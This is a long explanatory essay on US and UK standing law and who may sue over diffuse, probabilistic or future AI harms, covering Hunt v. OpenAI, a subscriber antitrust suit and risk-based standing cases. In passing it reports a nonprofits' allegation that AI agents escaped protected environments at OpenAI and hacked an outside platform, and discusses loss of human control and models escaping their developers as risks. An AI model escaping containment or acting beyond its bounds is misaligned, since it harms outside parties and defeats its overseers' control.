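# Who can legally challenge AI harms to the wider public and to future generations

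## What a challenger must show, and why widespread or future harm fits badly

Legal systems restrict who may ask a court to stop a harm or make someone pay for it. Most lawsuits about artificial intelligence (AI) meet those restrictions easily because the person suing can point to a loss, such as a job applicant whom a screening program turned down or an author whose books a company copied. For some of the harms that people fear most from AI, no one can point to such a loss, because the harm affects everyone a little, may never happen, or would fall on people not yet born. Whether anyone can challenge these harms depends on the country, the court and the kind of challenger, who might be a private person, a nonprofit, a state attorney general, a consumer body that sues for a whole group, or a public office that speaks for future generations.

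US courts have begun to receive such cases. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a resident's suit over the dangers AI poses to Hawaii. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five makers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) to halt further development, as ABC News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

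### Four questions in any case

In almost any legal system, a challenger has to answer four questions: who may bring the case, which legal duty the defendant broke, what the challenger must prove, and what the court can order.

In an ordinary accident, all of these questions can be answered from a single event. Suppose a company's delivery robot runs into a pedestrian and breaks her wrist. She may sue because she was the one injured. The company owed people on the pavement a duty of care. She uses medical records and the robot's logs to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her fall, and the court orders the company to pay her. The court could also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, though it would probably not order every robot off the street because of one broken wrist.

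A challenger can succeed on one of the four questions and fail on the others. In the UK Supreme Court's *Walton v The Scottish Ministers* (2012), the chairman of a local group challenged a plan for a bypass round Aberdeen and succeeded only in showing that he was entitled to bring the challenge. The judges held that ministers had broken no duty to consult the public about the disputed stretch of road. They added that even if he had won on the law, they would not have made an order against the scheme, because too many other public and private interests would have suffered.

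Lawyers call the rule on who may sue *standing*. People often confuse it with a *cause of action*, which is a legal rule that the defendant allegedly broke and that this challenger has the right to enforce. Brennan (1979), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Davis v. Passman*, a sex-discrimination case against a congressman, wrote that standing depends on the plaintiff's stake in the dispute, while a cause of action depends on whether the plaintiff belongs to the class of people who may enforce that right. His opinion mentions a fund that Congress had set up to protect investors. Investors had something to lose if the fund did nothing, but the Court had held that only the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, could go to court to make the fund do its duty. A legislature could write an AI safety statute in the same way, creating a duty that protects everybody but letting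 only one official enforce it.

US federal courts apply a demanding test for standing, which the Supreme Court set out in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, meaning a concrete, personal harm that has happened or is imminent. The defendant must be the likely cause of that injury, and the order the plaintiff wants must be likely to cure or prevent it (redressability). The plaintiffs in that case were doctors and medical associations who objected to looser federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, which they neither prescribed nor used. *FDA v. AHM Decision Analysis* (2024), a commentary by the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, highlights the Court's summary of the test, which it borrowed from Justice Antonin Scalia: "What's it to you?" American state courts need not apply the federal rules, according to *Substantial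 Interest* on the legal reference site Justia, and other countries have their own rules.

### Diffuse, probabilistic and future harm

A diffuse harm reaches so many people that nobody suffers it in a distinct way. Slow damage to public information is one example. Cheap generated text and images fill up search results, product reviews and local news, and over some years people find it harder to tell what is true. Every reader is slightly worse off, to about the same degree. A politician defamed by a fake video can sue, but only over her own reputation, and winning would not repair the wider damage. Everyone else has no personal stake, or one too small to justify the cost of a suit, as Smuha (2021) argued in *Beyond the individual*.

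The US Supreme Court considered a more everyday version of this problem in 1923. Harriet Frothingham, a taxpayer, objected to federal spending on the health of mothers and infants, and the Court found her interest in the Treasury's money "comparatively minute and indeterminate". But US courts accept a concrete harm even when many people share it, Justia explains. If a faulty AI system wiped out a million savings accounts, every account holder could sue. Damage to public information is harder to challenge because nobody can identify a distinct part of the harm that is theirs.

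A probabilistic harm is one that might happen but hasn't yet. The standard AI example is a small chance of a mass-casualty event, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people. That averages 100 deaths a year, enough to get most consumer products taken off the market. But in nearly every year nobody dies, so a court would find no injured person. A challenge would fail because the injury is neither actual nor imminent. Frothingham's case failed for a different reason, because death is clearly a concrete and personal injury. After an epidemic, many people could sue, but an injunction would come too late to prevent it.

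The chance of harm is also hard to estimate. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened the nonprofits' suit, cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of about 25 percent that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That is a guess about a whole technology over many years, but a court would want to know how much risk the defendant's next decision adds. Privacy law has a similar difficulty. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on accountability for algorithms, points out that the harm from a data leak may depend on later events, such as thieves combining several stolen databases.

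Future harm falls on people who do not yet exist when someone makes the decision that causes it. Loss of human control over AI is the obvious example. If, decades from now, AI systems ran most of the economy and the armed forces and nobody could correct them or switch them off, people born afterwards would live under an arrangement they had no part in choosing and could not undo. Even if a court accepted that this was certain to happen, the people who would bear most of the harm could not sue, instruct a lawyer or give evidence today.

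American courts let one person assert another's rights in narrow circumstances. According to *Proper Parties, Proper Relief* (Baude and Bray, 2023), the person suing must have a close relationship with the absent person, and something must keep the absent person from suing. Future generations seem to meet the second condition, since people who don't exist yet can't sue. A close relationship is harder to show, because no living person has an obviously better claim than any other to speak for everyone born after 2100. Trustees and guardians also routinely sue for others, but someone has to appoint them first.

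Actual cases mix these harms. Loss of control, for example, is both uncertain and distant, and it would affect everyone. The distinctions still matter because a reform that addresses one kind of harm can leave the others unaddressed. Letting any concerned citizen sue would help with damage to public information, but it would not make a judge less reluctant to act on a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm.

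### Training a model, releasing it, and governments that use or permit it

A challenger also has to choose which decision to contest. It may be a company's decision to train or test a model (a development decision) or to release the model or put it to use (a deployment decision). It may also be a government's decision to use an AI system or permit others to.

A challenger has the most to work with after an AI system is released, because there is then a product, a release date, public promises and customers, some of whom will have been harmed. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI, lists the outputs and decisions of working systems as a common target. The cases that reach US federal judges are often about money. *Visible to the Court* (2026), which examined AI litigation in federal court opinions, counted 37 class actions, in which many people with similar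 claims sue together, and 23 investor or shareholder plaintiffs. About 14 of the investor cases alleged securities fraud or misleading statements about what a product could do. An investor who overpaid for shares can sue over what the company said without showing that its model endangers anyone.

Government officials act under statutes and often have to consult, give reasons or issue a permit, so a challenger has a text to compare with what they did. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted lawfully. Someone denied a benefit by a government algorithm can easily show a personal stake in the decision. That is much harder for someone who complains that a regulator let a company release a model. In the mifepristone case, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that causation is usually harder to show when the plaintiff complains about how the government regulates, or fails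 to regulate, somebody else.

Training is the hardest of the three to challenge. The model has no customers yet, so laws that protect buyers and users don't cover anyone. Training takes place inside a company's data centres, usually with no public record, so outsiders may not learn that it has started, let alone what the company's own tests have found. Opponents of a nuclear plant can challenge its licence, but in many places a company needs no permit to train a model, so there is often no official decision to challenge.

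Lawsuits do sometimes challenge training indirectly. Authors have sued AI companies for copying their books as training data. They have a personal stake because the companies took something of theirs, but such suits protect only the books. Testing can also hurt strangers directly. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover it. The platform presumably has a claim over the break-in. It is much less clear that the break-in lets anyone challenge the decision to train the next, more capable model, which is the decision that matters if the danger lies in such a model existing at all.

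### Why courts limit who may sue, and what the limits cost

The case for limiting standing starts from how courts establish facts. American and British judges do not usually commission research, but choose between two sides that each have something to lose and that bring evidence and attack each other's. Older American opinions, quoted by Justia, defended standing because a personal stake produces the "concrete adverseness" that sharpens the issues. Elliott's *The Functions of Standing* treats this as one of at least three separate functions that the Supreme Court has given the doctrine under the heading of "separation of powers". In a dispute over one model and one injury, a court can ask what the company knew and what a fix would have cost, but a dispute over whether AI is too dangerous gives it very few specific facts to examine. This is a decent argument for insisting on facts but a weaker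 one for insisting on an injured plaintiff, since a nonprofit with technical staff might well argue a case about catastrophic risk better than the pedestrian with the broken wrist would.

American judicial opinions now give more weight to the division of work between courts and legislatures. In the mifepristone case, the Supreme Court said that citizens who object to what the law allows others to do can take their concerns to the executive and the legislature. Baude and Bray add that some injuries properly belong to the public, and that a private plaintiff who enforces them may be doing the executive's job. For AI, this division of work seems the strongest of the reasons, because an order to stop training frontier models would affect users, workers, investors and rival companies, hardly any of whom would be in the courtroom. Baude and Bray also stress that a broader remedy requires a stronger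 showing from the plaintiff, and halting a whole line of development would be among the broadest remedies.

Another concern is that if a harm to everyone let everyone sue, courts could in theory face millions of claims about the same model. The lower court in *Davis v. Passman* had worried about a similar deluge. Brennan was not persuaded, and quoted an earlier judge, John Marshall Harlan, for the view that refusing to hear cases on this ground alone amounts to a judgment about whose interests matter. The worry looks even weaker for a diffuse harm, because few people have reason to pay a lawyer. A more realistic worry is that determined groups would file the same challenge in one court after another until a judge agreed with them.

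These limits awkwardly make an unlawful act that hurts everybody equally harder to challenge than one that hurts a few. Justice Clarence Thomas came close to this point at the hearing in the mifepristone case when he asked the government's lawyer for an example of someone who could challenge the regulator's actions, as Dorf on Law recounted in *Does Any Party Have Standing to Challenge FDA Drug Approvals?* (2024). The Court eventually answered that the lack of any other possible plaintiff is no reason to let this one sue, and that some issues may be left to politics. Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, described critics of the standing doctrine on both left and right. One of them, a federal appeals judge appointed by Trump, called it "incoherent in theory and easily manipulable in practice".

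British judges have taken the opposite approach. In *Walton*, Lord Reed accepted that courts may turn away a "mere busybody", but he thought the rule of law would fail if nobody could challenge an unlawful act because it affected everyone equally (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Standing and discretion*, 2012). Under the UK Supreme Court's approach, judges consider a challenger's personal interest partly at the end of the case, when a weak interest can count against granting the order he wants.

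Much of this disagreement is about whether legislators will act when courts decline to. They might act on damage to public information, since the people it harms can vote, although those voters would be relying on the damaged information. Legislators have the power to act early against a small chance of catastrophe, but little electoral reason to. People born in 2100 cannot vote now, so leaving their complaint to the legislature comes close to dismissing it. Lord Reed's argument also has a gap, because it concerns unlawful acts. Walton was challenging ministers whose powers came from a statute, but a private company that trains a dangerous model may not be breaking any existing rule. In that case, a generous law of standing would let a challenger into court with no rule to enforce.

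## The personal stake that US federal courts require

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words as a limit on who may sue, so Congress cannot remove the limit by statute. A plaintiff has to show injury in fact, causation and redressability. The defendant can insist on this before either side has produced any evidence about whether an AI system is dangerous.

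### How the Supreme Court tightened the test

The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). American agencies were helping to fund building projects abroad, and a conservation group wanted them to check first for harm to endangered species. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and intended to go back some day. The Court held that "some day" was too vague to make their injury imminent. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, but admitted that requiring them to buy plane tickets before suing might seem trivial.

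The statute in *Lujan* allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not turn everyone's interest in lawful government into a personal injury. A federal law that let anyone sue over reckless AI development would meet the same objection.

Congress has some power over what counts as an injury. For example, the *Lujan* majority accepted that a statute can protect a person's interest in living in a racially integrated community, which older law did not recognise (Beske 2026, *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*). Justice Kennedy added that Congress may "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that courts would not otherwise accept. Two later decisions took back much of this power.

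In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), a people-search website published a profile of Thomas Robins that wrongly gave him a wife, children, a graduate degree and a comfortable income. A federal law on consumer reports entitled him to sue over such mistakes. The injury was personal, since the profile was about him, but the Court said it also had to be concrete, meaning real and not abstract. A wrong postcode in a person's file, for example, probably harms nobody. The Court said judges should ask whether an intangible harm resembles something that English or American courts have traditionally let people sue over. It sent the case back to the lower court, which decided Robins could sue.

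In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a risk of harm that never comes about cannot by itself support a claim for damages. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent misleading reports to businesses about 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the lawsuit. The Court compared that harm to defamation and let those 1,853 people claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts about them had stayed in TransUnion's files and exposed them only to a risk of harm. A serious and imminent risk can still support a claim for an injunction.

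Beske objects that the Court has left Congress able to use private damages suits to compensate people for past harm, but no longer to prevent harm. A 2003 law against identity theft barred shops from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt, and let customers who got an offending receipt claim up to $1,000. The regulator rarely hears about such receipts, so Congress was in effect paying customers to notice them. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court has turned those customers away because no thief had used their card numbers.

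That objection is stronger for an AI catastrophe than for a stolen card number, because a bank can refund the money. A law that paid $1,000 to everyone endangered by a reckless AI release would probably fail in federal court under *TransUnion*. But people who fear a catastrophe mostly want an injunction, which *TransUnion* leaves possible, though they would still have to prove that the danger is imminent.

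In the 2024 mifepristone case, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the doctors and medical associations who sued lacked standing. Some of the doctors feared that they would have to help complete abortions against their conscience, but federal law already protected them from that. They also predicted that extra patients would take up their time and raise their insurance costs, which the Court found too speculative. The medical associations had spent money on studies and petitions against the drug, but the Court held that an organisation cannot give itself standing by spending money to oppose something. That makes standing harder for AI safety groups to establish, because they spend most of their money on research and advocacy.

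### Harms that many people share

People can sue over an injury that many others share. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to make a lobbying organisation disclose its donors and political spending. Almost every other voter lacked the same information. The Court let the group sue because a statute entitled them to the information and they could have used it to decide how to vote.

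One way to tell this kind of harm from a general grievance is by what the plaintiff would gain from winning. The voters in *Akins* would have gained records. Someone who sues because an AI company is behaving recklessly would gain only the knowledge that it had stopped, as would everyone else. If a federal statute entitled the public to see the results of a company's safety tests, someone the company refused might have a case like the one in *Akins*, but winning it would get her the documents without stopping the company from building the model.

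A plaintiff who says that an AI system will probably kill her, along with most people on Earth, also has more than a general grievance, but she would have difficulty showing that this is likely to happen soon. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent such a disaster.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in May 2025 and represented himself. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, he explained that he had spent two years trying to get the state legislature to set up an Office of AI Safety, but the proposals died early. He wanted a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company showed that it had comprehensive safety measures. He described this as a pause rather than a permanent ban. His conditions included that OpenAI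 restore its earlier promise to put 20 percent of its computing resources into safety research and follow its own published safety plans.

Hunt made five claims, all under Hawaii law:

- public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares
- breach of the public trust, a duty in Hawaii's constitution to conserve natural resources
- defective design, on the ground that the products were less safe than consumers would expect
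- failure to warn people about known risks
- negligent design, meaning that OpenAI had put commercial interests ahead of reasonable care

Hunt argued that the Hawaii Supreme Court gives standing to people with technical expertise and a long involvement in a public issue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii replied that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal rules, whatever a state court might accept.

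On injury, the judge quoted eight passages from Hunt's complaint and italicized the hesitant words. Hunt alleged that professional jobs "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and that tourism faced "potential" disruption. The Supreme Court had said in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and the judge found Hunt's fears too speculative to meet that standard. The judge also found the economic and social harms too general to be concrete.

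The harms Hunt alleged were not personal either, because he had not shown that AI would affect him differently from any other resident. His expertise did not make them personal. The judge cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which Johnson, a computer specialist, had challenged the American military's ability to launch nuclear missiles in response to a computer warning. The appeals court had called Johnson's professional insight "irrelevant". The precedent is close because Johnson was also an expert who feared that a machine would cause many deaths.

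The judge considered causation and redressability together but focused almost entirely on redressability. OpenAI had pointed out that other companies offered AI systems to the public, that Hunt had not alleged theirs were any safer, and that an order against OpenAI would leave them free to operate in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and that acting against a major contributor to a problem does some good even if others continue. The judge agreed with OpenAI because Hunt had not explained how removing one company's products would cure the problems he described while comparable systems remained available.

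The strength of this argument depends on the harm. If OpenAI left Hawaii, people who used ChatGPT to write fake reviews would quickly switch to another chatbot, and the state would be no better off. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from one company's most advanced model, because rivals may have nothing equivalent. Applied strictly, the argument would protect every company in a crowded market, since each could say that its competitors would cause the same harm. A plaintiff can partly avoid this problem by suing several developers at once, as the nonprofits did in November 2026, although foreign companies would probably still be beyond the court's reach.

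Hunt lost the public trust claim on a different ground, the cause of action, because the duty in Hawaii's constitution binds the state and its agencies, and OpenAI is a private company. He had relied on what he called the landmark Nāwahine settlement of 2024, according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), but the young people who won that climate settlement had sued a state department. OpenAI also argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reported. The judge did not need to rule on that argument, or on whether AI safety is a political question that courts must leave alone.

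The judge dismissed only the public trust claim for good. He let Hunt rewrite the other four because Hunt could "conceivably" plead an actual or imminent injury of his own. Hunt had listed risks to Hawaii's economy, culture and elections, but had said very little about what would happen to him. The judge also warned Hunt that, as a lawyer, he would get none of the leniency that courts show to non-lawyers who represent themselves.

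Hunt filed a new complaint and a new request for an emergency order. His original request had lapsed when he rewrote his complaint in May. On 9 October 2025 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). A week later, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reported the company's reply that possible future harms to Hawaii were not an injury, and that barring it from the state would not cure them anyway. The legal press does not appear to have reported a ruling on the new complaint or the request.

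The Hawaii judge also quoted an earlier decision, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal court in Northern California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. That court accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", and that their policy grievances did not belong in a federal court. Opponents of AI lawsuits will no doubt keep quoting that line, but it is weak authority because the quoted passage does not analyze injury, causation and redressability, and one federal trial court's ruling does not bind another. *Hunt* is more useful because the judge analyzed those elements.

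### Why Massachusetts could sue over the climate

Hunt's best precedent was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts complained that rising seas were eroding its coast. The agency answered that American car rules would make little difference while other countries' emissions kept growing. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, which was much like OpenAI's point about its rivals, and held that Massachusetts could sue even though nobody knew how much the rules would slow global warming.

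The Hawaii judge called the precedent "easily distinguishable", because Congress had authorised challenges to the agency's decisions. Massachusetts had a procedural right, a right to make an official follow a required process. In the standard illustration, from *Lujan*, someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can demand the environmental study that the law requires, even though the study may not stop the dam and the builders may not finish it for years. The neighbour must still have something concrete to lose, such as a house, but courts then relax their usual demands about how soon the harm will come and how surely a court order would prevent it. Hunt had no such right, because no statute he relied on required OpenAI to follow any procedure before it offered a chatbot in Hawaii.

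The distinction is sound, but part of the reasoning in *Massachusetts* does not depend entirely on a statute. The Supreme Court said that a remedy can be enough if it slows or reduces a harm, even if it doesn't solve the whole problem. Hunt could have relied more on this point if he had first shown an injury. Massachusetts also had the advantage of being a state, which the Supreme Court said entitled it to special consideration.

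The Supreme Court has since been fairly generous about partial remedies where money is at stake. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California rules that pushed carmakers to sell more electric cars. Their opponents argued that carmakers might keep making electric cars even without the rules. The Court let the producers sue, by seven votes to two, because ending the rules would probably lead to at least some extra fuel sales. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), it let a candidate challenge a rule on counting late-arriving postal ballots without proving that the rule hurt his chances. Two dissenting justices thought his interest in a lawful count was no different from any voter's. Both decisions kept the three elements but made it easier for businesses that stand to lose sales and candidates for office to sue. They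 offer little to a resident worried about AI.

Governments can fail the test too. On 30 April 2025 the United States sued Hawaii to stop it from suing oil companies over climate change, and Hawaii sued them the next day anyway, according to the U.S. District Court's *USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss* (2026). The federal government predicted higher energy costs across the country and interference with its foreign policy. The court dismissed the case for good. Jones Day's law firm commentary *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) explains that the government had failed on all three elements, and that the court regarded its claims of harm to federal sovereignty, energy policy and commerce as mere "legal conclusions". Judges' distrust of activists therefore doesn't fully explain Hunt's loss, since the same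 federal district turned away the Justice Department for being too vague about who would be harmed.

### Subscribers who object to a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in Northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, most of the alleged coordination happened on a single day, 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down and the leaders of the other three companies voiced agreement within hours.

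Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the subscribers who sued built their complaint from such public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that the company did not need to wait for one. The subscribers object to rivals slowing down together for safety, which they say will make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company doing so alone.

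Unlike Hunt, these plaintiffs have a federal statute written for people in their position, so the court does not have to decide whether a nineteenth-century idea of public nuisance covers chatbots. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A companion law, the Clayton Act of 1914, lets private people claim damages for injury to their "business or property" and seek an injunction against "threatened loss or damage". Customers who overpay because of an illegal agreement have long been able to sue.

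Their injury is also financial, a kind that judges readily recognise. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and an agreement delays a better model by six months, she has spent $120 on a worse service than she should have received. Her injury counts even if millions of others lost the same amount. ChatGPT subscribers sued over money in the *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025), alleging that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had injured them by restricting competition.

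The four subscribers' case is weakest on timing, because they sued six days after Amodei's essay and complained mainly about what their subscriptions would be worth later. A judge who italicized Hunt's "could" and "may" might find this harm speculative too. Nobody can say for certain which models the companies would have released without an agreement, or when, and a dissatisfied subscriber can cancel. If no release had been delayed by the time they sued, *TransUnion* would probably bar damages for the mere risk of a delay.

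But subscribers could wait a year or two, compare the companies' releases with their plans, add up what they paid, and sue for a loss that had already happened. A court could still compensate them in full. Someone who fears a catastrophe needs to sue before it happens. This seems to be the largest difference between the two kinds of plaintiff, and better drafting would not remove it.

Competition among AI companies, which hurt Hunt's case, helps the subscribers. They have sued all four companies they accuse, so an injunction would bind everyone in the alleged agreement. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If that is right, the companies would not slow down without an agreement, which suggests that the agreement causes any slowdown and that development would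 speed up if the agreement ended. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each company could still decide to slow down alone, which the subscribers concede would be lawful. The next model might therefore arrive no sooner even if a court ended the agreement.

The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the subscribers may well lose because public expressions of agreement are not necessarily a binding deal. On standing, though, they are better placed than the public is to contest a speed-up. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private agreements. That danger is far graver than a disappointing chatbot, but his clients' plausible claim to be in court rests on the subscription fee.

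People who want AI development to slow down could try to copy this approach, since many of them pay for chatbots too. A subscriber might claim that a company rushed out a product less safe than its advertising promised. A federal magistrate judge in California let part of a proposed class action over Claude's usage limits go forward because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. But under *TransUnion* a plaintiff needs standing for each remedy she requests. A subscriber who paid for a safer chatbot than she got could ask for a refund or more honest advertising, but an order to stop training the next model would not repair that loss.

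## How likely a harm must be before a court will hear the case

Unlike the subscribers, people who fear an AI catastrophe cannot wait for a loss before suing, so they must persuade a federal judge that a future harm is likely enough to count as an injury. The Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold. It uses two phrases, "certainly impending" and "substantial risk", which lower courts have applied very unevenly.

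### Two phrases from the Supreme Court

Both phrases appear in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, which the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 2013. A 2008 law had widened the American government's power to intercept foreigners' calls and emails. Lawyers, journalists and others who regularly spoke to people abroad sued on the day it became law. An appeals court let them continue because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their conversations.

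The Supreme Court found that too generous. Justice Samuel Alito listed five things that would all have to happen: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use the new law rather than another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and capture conversations with these particular plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had also paid for precautions such as travelling to meet people in person, but Alito wrote that nobody can "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending.

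In a footnote, though, Alito conceded that the Court had not always required literal certainty and had sometimes accepted a substantial risk that led people to take reasonable precautions. In a 2010 case, for example, alfalfa farmers could sue because genetically modified crops would probably contaminate theirs and they were already paying to prevent it. Alito did not say whether the two phrases mean different things, but in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) the Court treated them as alternatives, so a plaintiff may now satisfy either.

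A lawsuit over the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic would depend on a chain of events much like the one in *Clapper*. A malicious person would have to get past the model's safeguards and make a working pathogen, and the disease would then have to spread and reach the plaintiff. Several of these steps depend on strangers, and the Supreme Court said that plaintiffs cannot rely on speculation about "unfettered choices" by people outside the case. Evidence of past behaviour can help plaintiffs show that such choices are predictable. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court let states challenge a census question about citizenship because immigrant households would predictably respond less often. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control depends less on strangers, although judges may find it more speculative in other ways.

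*Clapper* may be weakening. In the *Bost* election case, the Supreme Court (2026) repeated that the cost of a precaution counts as an injury only if the precaution guards against a substantial risk of some other harm. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, thought the candidate met that test by paying people to watch the count, partly because campaigns normally do so. *Standing in and after Bost* (Re, 2026) notes that the lawyers in *Clapper* were also taking precautions normal for their profession, and suggests that Barrett's opinion is a sign that courts may read *Clapper* narrowly. On Barrett's reasoning, a hospital that pays for defences against AI-assisted hacking, as careful hospitals normally do, might have an injury to sue over. But only two justices took that view, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that it would let candidates "spend their way past" the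 injury requirement.

### Stolen data and a one-in-three chance

Lower courts have heard many data breach cases, in which thieves take thousands of people's records and most of those people lose nothing at first. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (Bradley and Young, 2024) cites several of these cases, and their results are hard to reconcile.

In *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled that patients could not sue over the disappearance of a laptop containing their records from a veterans' hospital in South Carolina. The patients alleged that a third of the people affected would suffer identity theft. The judges replied that two thirds would then suffer no harm, and found no substantial risk of harm. A year later, in *Hutton v. National Board of Examiners in Optometry*, the same court let optometrists sue because fraudsters had already opened credit card accounts in their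 names. In 2014, a federal judge in California let Adobe's customers sue without proof that anyone had misused their data, because hackers had deliberately spent weeks inside the company's systems collecting it.

Judges who allow data theft cases to proceed tend to look for evidence that the thief meant to use the data or has already defrauded other victims. They seem to give less weight to a numerical estimate of the risk. Someone suing over an AI model would therefore probably benefit more from showing one documented attempt to make a weapon with it than from an expert's estimate that such attempts have a 5 percent chance of succeeding.

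### Skin cancer among half a million members

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulators, has done the most to calculate how likely a harm is. The main example is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with 490,274 members, complained that the agency had allowed too much use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet light. An organisation can sue for its members if, among other things, at least one of them could have sued alone.

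NRDC's expert expected the rule to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. In March 2006 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case. The judges divided 10 deaths by 293 million Americans and by the 145 years that the expert's model covered, which gave each person a 1 in 4.2 billion chance of dying from the rule each year. They quoted an industry expert who said that even if NRDC's members were immortal, it would take about 12,000 years for the first of them to die from the rule.

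The same judges withdrew that ruling in August. The agency's own expert had told them that a yearly risk figure was impractical and a lifetime figure more appropriate. The industry put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the agency put it at 1 in 129,000. The D.C. Circuit inferred from these figures that "two to four" NRDC members would develop cancer, and let NRDC sue.

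The reversal came more from a change in how the judges measured the risk than from new science. In March they had focused on deaths per year, and in August they looked at nonfatal cancers per lifetime. Their March opinion also put the risk of nonfatal skin cancer at 1 in 21 million over 145 years, but this seems to be a mistake, because their own method gives that figure for a single year. Over an 80-year life, the risk would be roughly 1 in 265,000, not far from the industry figure they accepted in August.

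If each of NRDC's 490,274 members has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting cancer, the group can expect about 2.5 cases. If the risks are independent, the chance that no member gets cancer is (1 − 1/200,000)^490,274, or about 9 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 91 percent. The judges did not calculate this probability, and they expressed no opinion on whether courts should take a quantitative approach at all. NRDC still lost, because the international decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

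The court became much stricter a year later. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, challenged a federal rule on tyre-pressure warnings in new cars as too weak. The D.C. Circuit (2007) said that such a challenger must show both that the decision substantially increases the risk and that the total risk, including the increase, is substantial. Doubling a 1 in 100 billion risk would not be enough, since the doubled risk would still be trivial.

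The judges also refused to add up the members' small risks. They wrote that combining 130,000 remote claims did not help the group, and quoted an earlier statement that the "law of averages is not a substitute for standing". This is hard to reconcile with the same court's inference about NRDC's members ten months earlier. The judges also declined to treat the risk itself as the injury, because everyone in the population receives "the same dose of risk". They warned that otherwise almost any citizen could challenge almost anything a regulator did.

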